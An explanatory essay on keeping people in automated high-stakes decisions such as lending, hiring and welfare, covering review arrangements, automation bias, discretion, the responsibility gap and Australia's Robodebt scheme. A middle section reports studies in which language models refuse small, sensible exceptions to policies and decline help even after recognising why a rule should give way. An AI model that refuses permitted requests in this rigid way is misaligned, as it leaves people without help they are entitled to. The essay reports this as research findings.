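# Keeping people in high-stakes AI decisions: the arguments and the evidence

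## What does it mean to keep a person in an AI decision?

Human review of an AI decision means that a person examines an AI system's output on a particular case and can change the result. The reviewer may be a recruiter, a loan officer, an examiner or a doctor. A solely automated decision takes effect without any human judgment on the case. Employers, lenders, universities and hospitals use AI systems to score, rank or make decisions about the people who come to them. Laws and company policies often require a person somewhere in the process, but they differ widely on the stage at which that person is involved and what he or she can do. People use the term "human in the loop" for both a loan officer who reads a whole file and a clerk who confirms several hundred results a day.

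The question matters most in high-stakes decisions, which change a person's legal position or affect their money, work, health, education or housing to a similar degree. A decision is adverse if it refuses, ends or worsens something the person applied for or already had. UK data protection law tests for similarly serious effects, and the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published draft guidance on the test. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) ("ADM" is automated decision-making), the automatic refusal of an online credit application counts as significant, while a video service's choice of what to recommend next usually does not. Similar decisions can also affect one person greatly and another hardly at all. The ICO advises organisations that cannot reliably identify who will be greatly affected to apply the legal safeguards to everyone.

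### One loan application, stage by stage

Suppose a woman applies for a loan on a bank's website. At intake she enters her income, job and address, and the bank's software fetches her credit report from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's borrowing. An employee can check documents here and correct mistakes that would otherwise affect every later stage. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter in a manual for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, describes one such mistake. If a lender fails to report a customer's credit limit, the scoring model might use the highest balance she ever drew instead. She then appears to be using more of her available credit than she is, and her score may fall. The chapter's text dates from 2007, but the basic method has not changed.

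The next step is scoring, which at its simplest means that the bank assigns points to each answer on the form and adds them up. An applicant might get 40 points for eight years in the same job, 25 for owning her home and 60 for her income, for a total of 125. Credit bureaus also sell scores. The best-known US version runs from 300 to 850 and ranks borrowers by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments in the next 24 months. People choose the data and set the points long before this applicant appears, so the ICO does not count designing a system as involvement in the system's decisions.

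The score becomes a recommendation when the bank compares it with a cut-off. Some banks use two scores, each with its own cut-off. They accept an applicant who passes both and reject one who fails both. An applicant who passes only one falls into what the FDIC calls a gray area. The FDIC advises banks to track past losses for each combination of scores and adjust the cut-offs accordingly. A bank could also refer these applicants to a loan officer.

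At the decision stage the bank commits itself. A loan officer may confirm the recommendation or depart from it, or the software may simply carry it out. The bank then sends the applicant a notice of the outcome, perhaps with reasons, and an employee can write or check the explanation, although by this time the outcome is fixed. Last comes appeal. If the applicant objects, an employee can reopen the file and hear facts for which the form had no box. But an appeal depends on her making one, and she may not know that there is anything to challenge: as the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) points out, people are not always aware that an automated system has decided about them. (The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.)

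### Scoring models and language models

The points system above is a scoring model, which takes a fixed list of inputs and returns a number. The same inputs always give the same number. In newer versions, the bank uses machine learning, a family of methods for finding patterns in past cases, to work out how much each input should count, rather than setting the points by hand. These models can be far harder to explain than a table of points, but they too can use only the inputs on their list. If the applicant left work for a year to nurse a parent and the form has no field for the reason, the reason cannot affect her score.

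A language model is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in response to text. The language models of 2026 can take in a covering letter, a bank statement or a doctor's notes and return a recommendation with a paragraph of reasons. The year of nursing can therefore affect the recommendation, if somebody wrote it down. Some UK employers already use tools that score candidates on their written answers and interview transcripts, according to the ICO's *Key findings* on automated recruitment. A single process can also combine a language model, which extracts facts from documents, with a scoring model, which turns those facts into a number.

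Written reasons also change the reviewer's job. A score of 125 alone gives a loan officer little to agree or disagree with, whereas a well-written paragraph can persuade whether or not it is right. The paragraph also may not describe what produced the recommendation, since the model generates the explanation in the same way as any other text. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for language-model applications, warns, based on earlier work, that review becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to do or the output is fluent enough. It recommends giving reviewers evidence, citations, clear criteria and information about uncertainty. It also notes that most independent evaluations of such oversight have been done under simulated conditions.

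### Five arrangements

Engineers and lawyers usually describe the person's role in terms of a loop. Someone "in the loop" takes part in each decision, someone "on the loop" supervises, and a system with the person "out of the loop" runs alone. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, object that "human-in-the-loop" covers both a worker who labels training examples and a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. They propose a clearer test, in effect asking what happens if the person does nothing. If nothing can take effect without her, she is a gate. If the process continues without her but she can stop or change it, she is a switch. A rule that a loan officer must approve each loan makes her a gate, and a rule that gives her an hour to veto it makes her a switch. Older scales of automation place these two rules one step apart, but if the officer is ill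 that day, no loans are made under the first rule and all of them are made under the second.

With that test in hand, five arrangements can be told apart.

With *no person* in the decision, the system's output takes effect by itself. Upstart, a US company, comes close. More than 100 banks and credit unions use its AI models for lending, and in the third quarter of 2025, 91% of the loans it enabled needed no human intervention from the company, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. That figure covers only loans that were made, so it doesn't show how many refusals a person looked at.

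In some systems a person must approve every case, but what the reviewer can do beyond that varies. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a driver and a route planner. The planner may offer the driver a single route to accept or refuse, or several to choose from. It may also question her as it works, so that her answers shape the result and might even lead it to suggest taking the train. Similarly, a loan officer may only be able to approve or refuse a loan, may choose among loan sizes and rates, or may supply new facts that restart the calculation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of each case as the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and warns that it decays into rubber-stamping when volume is high.

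In selective review, the system completes most cases and sends the rest to a person, usually those where it is least certain or where a refusal is at stake. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that hands over a claim when income records conflict with the income declared. The reviewer can only correct mistakes in the cases the system sends, so a mistake made with high confidence can go unreviewed. The EDPS warns that automated systems are often poor at assessing the limits of their own abilities, and that even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built in a way to hand the case over.

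A person may be involved only to hear appeals. The ICO describes a retail bank whose software decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit. No employee looks at the case unless the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO says this decision lacks meaningful human involvement because a person must be able to change the result before the bank applies it.

*A person who monitors totals and can stop the system.* This supervisor watches approval rates, defaults, complaints or differences between groups, and can move the cut-off or switch the system off. Baum and Laux distinguish live monitoring, in which the supervisor can still catch an individual decision, from periodic review, which can only change later ones. If the bank wrongly refuses a loan on Monday, an audit on Friday may protect next week's applicants without helping Monday's. Monitoring is nevertheless the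 only one of the five arrangements designed to reveal patterns that can't be seen in any single file, such as a rising refusal rate in one district.

An organisation can combine several of these. A bank might leave small loans to the software, require a person's approval above a certain sum, hear appeals against any decision and audit the totals each month. The mix usually depends on risk. In a checklist for EU institutions, the EDPS (2026) asks for more formal and robust oversight where the danger to people's rights is high and accepts lighter forms elsewhere.

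### How a ranking can settle the result early

A process may officially have a human decision-maker who decides very little in practice. In one of the ICO's examples, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 places on its graduate and apprentice schemes. At five minutes each, reading them all would take one recruiter more than 800 hours, or about 20 working weeks. If a tool ranks the applicants and the recruiter reads from the top until the places are full, she chooses freely among the people she sees. But she never sees the applicant ranked 6,000th, so the ranking alone determines that applicant's rejection.

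Something similar happens even when the reviewer can open every file. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring manager sees each candidate's answers alongside a red, amber or green rating. She has been trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated decisions, even though she clicked the button. A single hiring round can therefore include human decisions for successful candidates and solely automated ones for unsuccessful candidates.

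The mistake seems to be common among employers that use these tools. The ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025, according to the *Introduction* to its recruitment findings, and most of those it spoke to thought the rules on automated decisions probably did not apply to them. It concluded that 16 were probably making such decisions about candidates. The ICO had picked employers that seemed likely to use automated tools, so the proportion is not representative of employers in general.

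Some filters, however, only apply a rule that the employer has already set. When software removes applicants who have no legal right to work in the country, the ICO does not treat the outcome as the system's own decision. A score for "adaptability" is different, because the software evaluates the candidate. A ranking can do harm without excluding anyone. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency. A doctor may eventually see all of them, but a patient whom the system wrongly ranks low will have waited longer.

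### Following the machine and overruling it

An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from what the AI system recommended. A reviewer can have the authority to override without using it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and advisers had the authority to change a job seeker's category. The EDPS reports that advisers had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to make changes, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

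Reviewers can rely on a machine's advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow the advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) observes in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that computer recommendations may seem infallible, and following them can also be a way to reduce one's own responsibility. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency to reject machine advice that is better than one's own judgment.

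Two rates measure a reviewer's effect on errors. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate is the share of its right outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Suppose a bank's system handles 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40 of those has a catch rate of 40%. If she also changes 45 of the 900 right outputs to wrong ones, her false override rate is 5%. The bank then has 105 errors, 60 from the system and 45 from the reviewer, which is five more than it would have had without her review.

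### Three arguments and an objection

*Flexibility.* Rules and statistical patterns fit most people but lead to wrong decisions about some, because what is true of a large group may not be true of each person in it. A reviewer with discretion, meaning the authority to depart from a general rule because of the facts of a particular case, can notice unusual circumstances and act on them.

*Accountability.* Someone harmed by a bad decision should be able to find a person who will explain it, answer for it and put it right. If a machine decides alone, it may cause harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, a problem known as a responsibility gap.

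*Moral capacity.* Some decisions call for moral judgment about what a person needs or deserves. On this view, only a being that understands what is at stake can make that judgment, so it is missing when software decides alone, even if the outcome is correct.

The objection to keeping a person in the decision is that reviewers often accept wrong AI advice and sometimes overturn right advice, so they may add cost and delay without adding protection. Their presence may even do harm. Chiodo and colleagues summarise a 2022 argument by Ben Green that it can lend legitimacy to a flawed system and shield the agencies and vendors behind it from accountability.

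## Do people handle unusual cases better than AI systems?

According to the flexibility argument, applying rules well requires discretion, and a person should exercise it. Rules make decisions consistent, so two applicants with the same income and the same debts get the same answer, whoever handles their applications. But people write rules for the cases they can foresee, and other cases turn up. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) uses the example of a restaurant that bans dogs to stop unruly pets disturbing its customers. A blind man arrives with a well-trained guide dog, and another customer brings a naughty monkey. Read literally, the rule excludes the guide dog and admits the monkey, although its purpose calls for the reverse.

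Many public services already depend on discretion of this kind. Lipsky (1980), in *Street Level Bureaucracy*, gave the name "street-level bureaucracies" to schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and other agencies whose workers deal directly with the public and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. Some of these workers' decisions need no discretion. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, contrasts two rules about dogs in Vancouver. The city issues a licence to any owner who supplies the right information and pays, so software can issue it. Deciding whether a dog is aggressive enough to need a muzzle takes judgment. McCann argues that an algorithm cannot exercise discretion, so the people around it have to keep that discretion where the law expects it.

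Taking discretion away from one official may give it to another. In the 1970s, mandatory minimum sentences became more common in the United States as a way to make punishment more consistent. Cen and Raghavan (2022) recount what followed in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*. Power moved from judges to prosecutors, who could bring excessive charges to obtain a guilty plea. Where murder carried an automatic death sentence, many juries refused to convict. In 1976, the Supreme Court ruled against mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime.

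### Individual justice and the right to be an exception

*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) makes the most demanding version of the argument, that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice. Individual justice here means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A system trained on past cases falls short of this ideal because it works by generalising. It is less clear whether people meet it. A loan officer's sense that an applicant is risky presumably comes from other applicants she has dealt with.

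Cen and Raghavan propose a more modest requirement, that a decision-maker may use a data-driven rule to harm someone only after taking care to exclude the possibility that the person is an exception to it. The greater the harm, the more care is due. They consider how much relevant information about the person the rule uses, how uncertain the prediction remains, and how much harm a mistake would do. More information cannot remove all the uncertainty, because some outcomes are unknowable in advance. Their extreme example is a rule that predicts at birth whether a child will commit murder. Even if the rule used every fact available that day, it would not justify confining the child for life.

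A person can invoke this right without proving that the decision was wrong. Such proof is often impossible. A defendant refused bail, for example, can never show that he would have come to court. Sentencing defendants by coin toss would be unacceptable even though some would get the correct sentence.

The right itself does not require a human decision-maker, however. Cen and Raghavan apply it both to machines and to people aided by machines, and a bank might satisfy it with software that never refuses a loan when its prediction is too uncertain. But they also make a factual claim that favours people, which is that a judge can take account of a new kind of fact, while most data-driven rules have fixed inputs. Scoring models have fixed inputs but language models do not, as the example of the loan applicant who spent a year nursing a parent showed. So the question for language models is whether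 they act on the unusual fact once they have it.

### The broken leg

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) recounts the classic example of an exception, in which the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a statistical model that predicts cinema attendance (1954). Suppose the model gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but a friend knows that he broke his leg this morning. However good the model's record, the friend should predict that he will stay at home, because the injury is almost decisive and the model lacks that information. If the model had already taken the injury into account, the friend's correction would count it twice.

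Few overrides rest on evidence as strong as a broken leg. Meehl's 1954 work is also the usual starting point for the evidence against expert judgment. According to *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), researchers have known since then that even very simple formulas often predict better than experts do. The cinema example suggests one reason. To improve on a forecast that is right nine times in ten, a person has to pick out cases in which it is wrong more often than right. A plaster cast identifies such a case, but an impression that an applicant is determined probably does not, and an expert who overrides the formula on every such impression will do worse than the formula. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, notes from earlier research that people often misjudge when to override an algorithm, even if they have information that it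 lacks.

That same study gives grounds for keeping the advisers, who work with an algorithm's predictions about students at Georgia State University. Roughly two-thirds of their interventions plausibly drew on context outside the algorithm, according to the summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). The advisers got this information from the students themselves. The estimate concerns the source of the information, so it does not establish that two-thirds of the interventions were right, but it suggests that much of what looks like flexible judgment is fact-finding. Child-welfare workers do something similar when they discuss an unclear case with colleagues and supervisors. Language models on their own did not replicate that process in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026).

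Whether adding human judgment makes decisions fairer seems to depend on the setting. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes two opposite results from earlier studies. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation, and the workers who screened child welfare calls reduced it to 9%. In pretrial detention, judges' discretion increased racial disparities.

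### How consistent are people's exceptions?

Officials with discretion do not always use it to look closely at the case in front of them. According to the summary by its publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, Lipsky's book finds that overburdened workers rely on routines and simplifications about clients, which undermines even-handed treatment. Zacka (2018), a political theorist, gives a psychological explanation in which officials who cannot live up to everything the job asks of them are driven, often unconsciously, to narrow their idea of what the job is.

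Discretion is also scarce, so even when it is used ideally, like cases are treated differently depending on when they arrive. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who can move only a limited number of households from emergency shelter to transitional housing, which is better but in short supply. In the simplest version, she has one such override to use over two periods. Suppose that half of all periods offer no gain from an override and the other half offer an average gain of 10 units of welfare. An override saved for the second period is then worth 5 on average, so she should use it in the first only for a gain of at least 5. A household that would gain 4 gets nothing if it arrives first, but might get the housing if it arrives second.

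In the model, how often the ideal caseworker overrides depends on how the gains are distributed, not on their overall size. If most gains are modest and a few are enormous, she waits for the enormous ones, but she uses her overrides early if the gains are all fairly similar.

Records from homelessness services in St. Louis show a pattern that partly fits. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when places opened up, and they departed from the usual assignment most often on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staffing and intake schedules could also explain the timing. The researchers reconstructed the rule for the usual assignment from the data, so an "override" doesn't necessarily mean that a caseworker saw a recommendation and rejected it.

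Judges have more time and training, and their decisions vary too. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. A woman is severely injured in a friend's car, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judges only had to decide which state's law applied. Some received a firm rule, to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others received a looser standard, to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experimenters took to be the state where both people lived. The judges reached the legally correct answer 52% of the time, and GPT-5 reached it in all 200 runs.

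A defender of discretion can reply that the judges were doing justice. Only 31% applied the cap, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases, and they avoided it more under the standard than under the rule. We would expect this pattern if judges used whatever freedom they had to compensate a disfigured woman in full. Posner and Saran take this possibility seriously and point out that 14 state supreme courts have struck down such caps.

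But that explanation doesn't fit one version of the case. In this version, the looser standard applied, the accident happened in Kansas, both people lived in Nebraska, and the injured woman was the more sympathetic of the two. The law, sympathy and the wish to compensate her fully all favoured Nebraska law, yet 46% of the judges who received this version chose Kansas law. They may have preferred the law of the place where the accident happened, as judges in the experiment tended to do. Each group was small, with 61 judges spread over eight versions. Still, these judges had identical files, and their choice of law made a difference of $500,000 to the plaintiff.

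### Do language models follow rules too closely?

Following the law strictly is a virtue in a routine case about damages, but applying a policy just as strictly is a fault when any sensible person would make an exception. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tested this by giving ten short scenarios to 303 people in the United States and to 13 language models. Each scenario stated a policy and a request that broke it to a varying degree. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has said not to pay more than $10, and the shop charges $10.01. Among the human participants, 92.3% would buy it. In another, a shirt company accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer's shirt arrived torn; 72.7% would accept the return. The models refused most exceptions, often regardless of how small the breach was.

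Instructions did little to make the models more flexible. Asked to reason about the flour in terms of consequences, GPT-4o answered that the extra cent might upset the friend. Further training worked better. Averaged over the scenarios compared, the gap between people's refusal rates and GPT-4o's was 42.6 percentage points. It fell to 29.3 after training on people's yes-or-no answers, and to 15.9 when the model was trained instead on just 50 written explanations per scenario. Models trained on one scenario also moved closer to people on others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash improved too, though yes-or-no answers worked slightly better than explanations for that model. The rigidity therefore seems to come from how companies train these models, which they can change.

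The experiment also measures success by agreement with members of the public, who bore no responsibility for the policy. In the welfare scenario, 79.1% of them approved benefits for a family one dollar over the income limit. A real benefits officer who did so might be breaking the law, and the researchers acknowledge that professionals may follow policy more closely than laypeople. The models had to answer yes or no, but in a real office the best response to a request just outside the rules is often to ask a supervisor.

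Nunes and colleagues asked a different question and found much less rigidity. People and models rated how far they agreed that someone had broken a rule, as in the guide dog case. Both gave weight to the rule's purpose as well as its wording. To rule out the possibility that the models were repeating published answers, the researchers wrote new examples after the models' training data ended. The pattern held for these examples, under different instructions and answer scales, and in later tests that included models from 2026.

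The two results are compatible if models can see why a rule should give way but still follow it. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, found something close to this in models from early 2026. They wrote requests for help getting around rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or allowed a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reason that undermined the rule, but they often still did not help. The experiment is limited as evidence about decisions because a user who wants to evade a rule is in a different position from an official with authority to waive it, and a company may want its model to be more cautious with the user.

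Giving an AI system authority to waive a rule may not be enough either. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The judges were more lenient to a remorseful defendant than to an unrepentant one, although remorse had no legal bearing on the appeal. GPT-4o was no more lenient to the remorseful defendant, even when the researchers told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. The judges' sympathy might help a person facing an unjust conviction, but a person they find unlikeable might prefer the model.

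Language models are not reliably consistent when no rule settles the case. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, had two models rank homeless households in St. Louis by need twice, using the households' answers to real questionnaires. Agreement between a model's first and second rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. These were small, older models, because the records were too sensitive to send to an outside company, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. GPT-5's 200 identical legal results, by contrast, were on a question about damages that the law answered, whereas ranking households means deciding how much each kind of hardship should count.

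A bank might still use a language model to find exceptions and leave the decision to a loan officer. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a model checked 11 applications against 36 of a lender's rules. It flagged 11 of the 13 departures from policy that staff had recorded and found others they had missed, such as a lack of collateral. It also raised some false alarms. The test was small, and it covered departures from written policy. An unusual fact that no rule mentions, such as a broken leg, is harder to find.

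### When every institution makes the same mistake

When many institutions use the same AI system, its mistakes fall on the same people each time. Cen and Raghavan give the example of an applicant who is rejected for job after job because a popular hiring algorithm underestimates them. They cite the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's point that people's mistakes are more varied, so a CV that puts off one employer may appeal to the next.

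Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their recruiters make mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. If the employers all use one screening tool with the same inputs and cut-off, the chance is 20%. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so an audit would have to track applicants across employers to detect the difference.

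An algorithm's mistake can reinforce itself. Cen and Raghavan describe a welfare algorithm, used by many agencies, that wrongly marks a few people as likely fraudsters. The agencies reject those people. Later versions of the algorithm learn from the people the agencies accepted, so nothing in the new data corrects the mistake.

Human variety is only a partial remedy, because recruiters do not make mistakes independently. If most of them distrust a gap in a CV, people will reject the applicant who nursed her parent just as software would, and the true figure will lie between 3 in 10,000 and 20%. If the recruiters all work down the same tool's ranking, most of the variety disappears. McCann quotes Zacka's view that officials must work as a group to keep a sufficiently diverse range of dispositions, which suggests that variety takes effort to maintain even among people.

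Institutions could instead get variety from software by using different models. Asking one model several times is a poor substitute. Nunes and colleagues adjusted the randomness of four models to match the spread of human answers as closely as they could, but the models' answers still varied only about half as much as people's, or slightly over half.

Variety also helps people most when they can try again elsewhere, as applicants for jobs and loans usually can. A welfare claimant with only one office to apply to gains nothing if an official in another town would have decided differently, unless she can appeal to a second official.

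## Who answers for a decision that a machine makes?

People who demand that someone answer for a decision may want at least four different things. Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan because it has confused her file with a stranger's. She may want an explanation of why the bank refused. She may want whoever was careless to take the blame and face criticism or punishment. If the refusal stopped her from buying a house, she may want compensation. And she probably still wants the loan, which requires a correction. People use "accountability" for all four, but any of them can occur without the others. The bank can compensate her even if nobody was at fault, a manager can lose his job while her refusal stands, and a clerk can explain the refusal accurately without being able to change it.

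According to the accountability argument, a person must take part in the decision so that somebody can answer for it. Philosophical debate about this argument has focused mostly on blame.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn create such a gap. He starts from the premise that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. Control means that she knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had a suitable choice of actions.

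With ordinary machines, we can use this condition to decide whom to hold responsible. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it within that specification takes over control and responsibility. If a man burns down his house with a candle that worked normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because candles aren't expected to explode.

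Matthias's next premise is that learning machines break this arrangement. Their behaviour depends partly on what they encounter in use, so the manufacturer cannot predict it and no manual can describe it. People cannot directly inspect what a neural network has learned and can only test how it behaves. A system that learns by trial and error while in use will also make errors while in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen or prevented the delay.

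Matthias also rejects two obvious remedies, supervising the machine and giving it up. In a growing number of situations, nobody can supervise the machine because it has information the operator lacks, it works too fast, or supervision would cost too much. Society will not give such machines up because simpler ones cannot do the work. Matthias concludes that moral practice and the law must both change if we are to avoid blaming people for things they could not control. Blaming the machine would achieve little, since punishment neither hurts nor improves it.

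The premise about supervision is weak for the decisions considered here. In a footnote on software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias dismisses the idea of having an expert check every result because the software is meant for places that have no expert. That may be true of a remote clinic, but a bank has loan officers, and it chooses whether they check every refusal and how much time they get for each.

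The premise about prediction is also open to challenge. A bank can estimate how many good applicants its software will refuse, even though it cannot say which ones. Matthias considers such statistics useless for assigning responsibility because they do not guarantee that the machine will get a particular case right, but he seems to dismiss them too quickly. If a bank expects its software to refuse three good applicants in every hundred and uses it anyway, its managers have chosen to impose that risk on people. The choice may be reasonable, but we can ask them to defend it.

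Later philosophers have divided the responsibility gap into four. The first is the lack of anyone to blame, which was Matthias's subject. The second is that people cannot explain to one another a decision in which a machine took part, and the third is that officials cannot account to the public for such decisions. The fourth is that those who build and use the systems have a weaker sense that preventing harm is their job. A remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. For example, a loan officer who signs a refusal gives the applicant someone to blame, but cannot explain the refusal without understanding it.

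Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argues that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Another argument is that a machine has no right of its own to act, so whoever puts it to work lends it their own right and accepts responsibility before it acts. This argument applies better to a bank that installs lending software than to a clerk whom the bank tells to use it.

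John Danaher accepts that there are gaps in responsibility and sees some value in them. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and making them is a heavy burden. A caseworker with one flat and two desperate families might be better off if a machine chose. But most refusals of loans and jobs are not tragic in this sense. Letting a machine choose also spares the official, while the family that is turned away may have nobody to complain to.

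### Blame without control

A human reviewer gives people someone to blame for a machine's decision, but she may be the wrong person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

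Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls a system "quasi-automated" if a person is included only to rubber-stamp its results. In one of his examples, border police receive the names of passengers whom an algorithm has marked as possible criminals. An officer can in theory ignore a name, but Wagner argues that in practice she will search the passenger, partly because the police use the results of searches to test and adjust the algorithm. She is personally liable for a mistaken search, but at the time he found no framework for holding the software's developers liable. His evidence that officers always follow the algorithm comes partly from conversations with people who know the work, so it is suggestive at best.

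The evidence on self-driving cars is firmer. In the studies Wagner cites, drivers needed around 10 seconds to regain basic control after the car handed over to them, and 30 to 40 seconds for adequate control. A driver who is handed control three seconds before a crash cannot prevent it, but she is easy to blame because she was in the car.

Wagner proposes seven signs that a reviewer is only a rubber stamp. Most concern her working conditions: she has too little time, training, support or information, she has to adapt to the system instead of the reverse, and she lacks the authority to override it or almost never does. The remaining sign is how much legal liability she bears. The more an organisation places on her, the more likely it is that she is there to take the blame if the system fails. This reverses the accountability argument, because clear individual responsibility becomes a reason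 for suspicion.

The law can encourage companies to add a person to an automated decision. Wagner points out that special rules for automated decisions often apply only if no person is involved, so a company can avoid them by adding one. Green makes a related criticism of oversight rules in general. Wagner proposes applying the same rules to quasi-automated decisions, much as the ICO treats a hiring manager's rejections as solely automated if the manager barely examined them.

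A reviewer's control can also shrink after she starts the job. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that she can remain formally responsible while pressure to work quickly gradually weakens her scrutiny. Spatola, a social psychologist, reports from his own experiments that outside advice changes how people evaluate their own decisions and whether they revise them. People who had come to rely on a system's direct answers were also less able to spot even obvious errors later. He does not give the size of these effects in the article, which is an opinion piece.

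### Robodebt: what the government automated

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated government decisions about welfare debts, and its victims spent years seeking all four kinds of accountability. The scheme began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. It did not use a learning system, so the unpredictability that worried Matthias played no part. The royal commission that investigated the scheme described "a system of business rules" that could not depart from defined actions, in a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

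The commission's overview, which the Tasmanian Times reprinted as *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), compares the scheme with the checks that preceded it. The Department of Human Services had long checked the income that welfare recipients declared against the income that employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch did not prove a debt. Each year, compliance officers took the roughly 20,000 most suspicious cases, checked the files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, required employers to state what they had paid and when.

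Under Robodebt, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, asking each recipient to go online and explain the mismatch. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain it, or confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. It then compared the average with the benefits she had received each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned nothing and claimed benefits for the first half of a year, then earned A$26,000 in the second half. The system would average her earnings over 26 fortnights and treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each one, including those when she had no income. She would appear to owe money even though she had declared everything correctly. The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, so the method was unlawful as well as inaccurate. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76%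 of those who had gone through the online process, had debts based on averaging. The system could also add a 10% penalty.

### What staff could do

The department deliberately left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters and told compliance officers to send callers back to the website. People who did reach an employee often got no explanation, according to a Senate committee chapter reproduced in *Robodebt* (2022). Their advocates often had to file freedom of information requests to find out where a debt had come from.

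Staff could not always stop the system either. The committee heard about a disability pensioner with a brain injury whose debt a tribunal was reviewing. The agency had noted on her file that recovery should pause, but she kept getting calls demanding payment. When her adviser complained, staff eventually said that a computer was making the calls and that they could not override it. They could only offer to reduce the amount she had to repay.

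After public criticism in 2017, the minister responsible restored some human work by requiring an employee to complete a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income. But the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records the commission's view that he was unwilling to consider significant changes to the scheme's fundamental features. Recipients still had to disprove their debts, and the system still averaged incomes. The employee's involvement did not make the debts lawful.

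People inside and outside the department objected. In January 2017, an employee emailed her concerns to the head of the department. The commission found that the head failed to engage with them. Welfare recipients who appealed to a tribunal sometimes won, because its members held that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department then recalculated those debts from other evidence but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

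### Who took the blame, and who paid

The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, after its own senior legal adviser had rejected the method and as it was about to settle a Federal Court case. In 2020 it said it would refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel debts of A$1.751 billion. A first class action settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. The Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion. The new compensation averages A$3,800 per registered claimant. Claimants who asked for an individual assessment may have to wait until mid-2028 or later.

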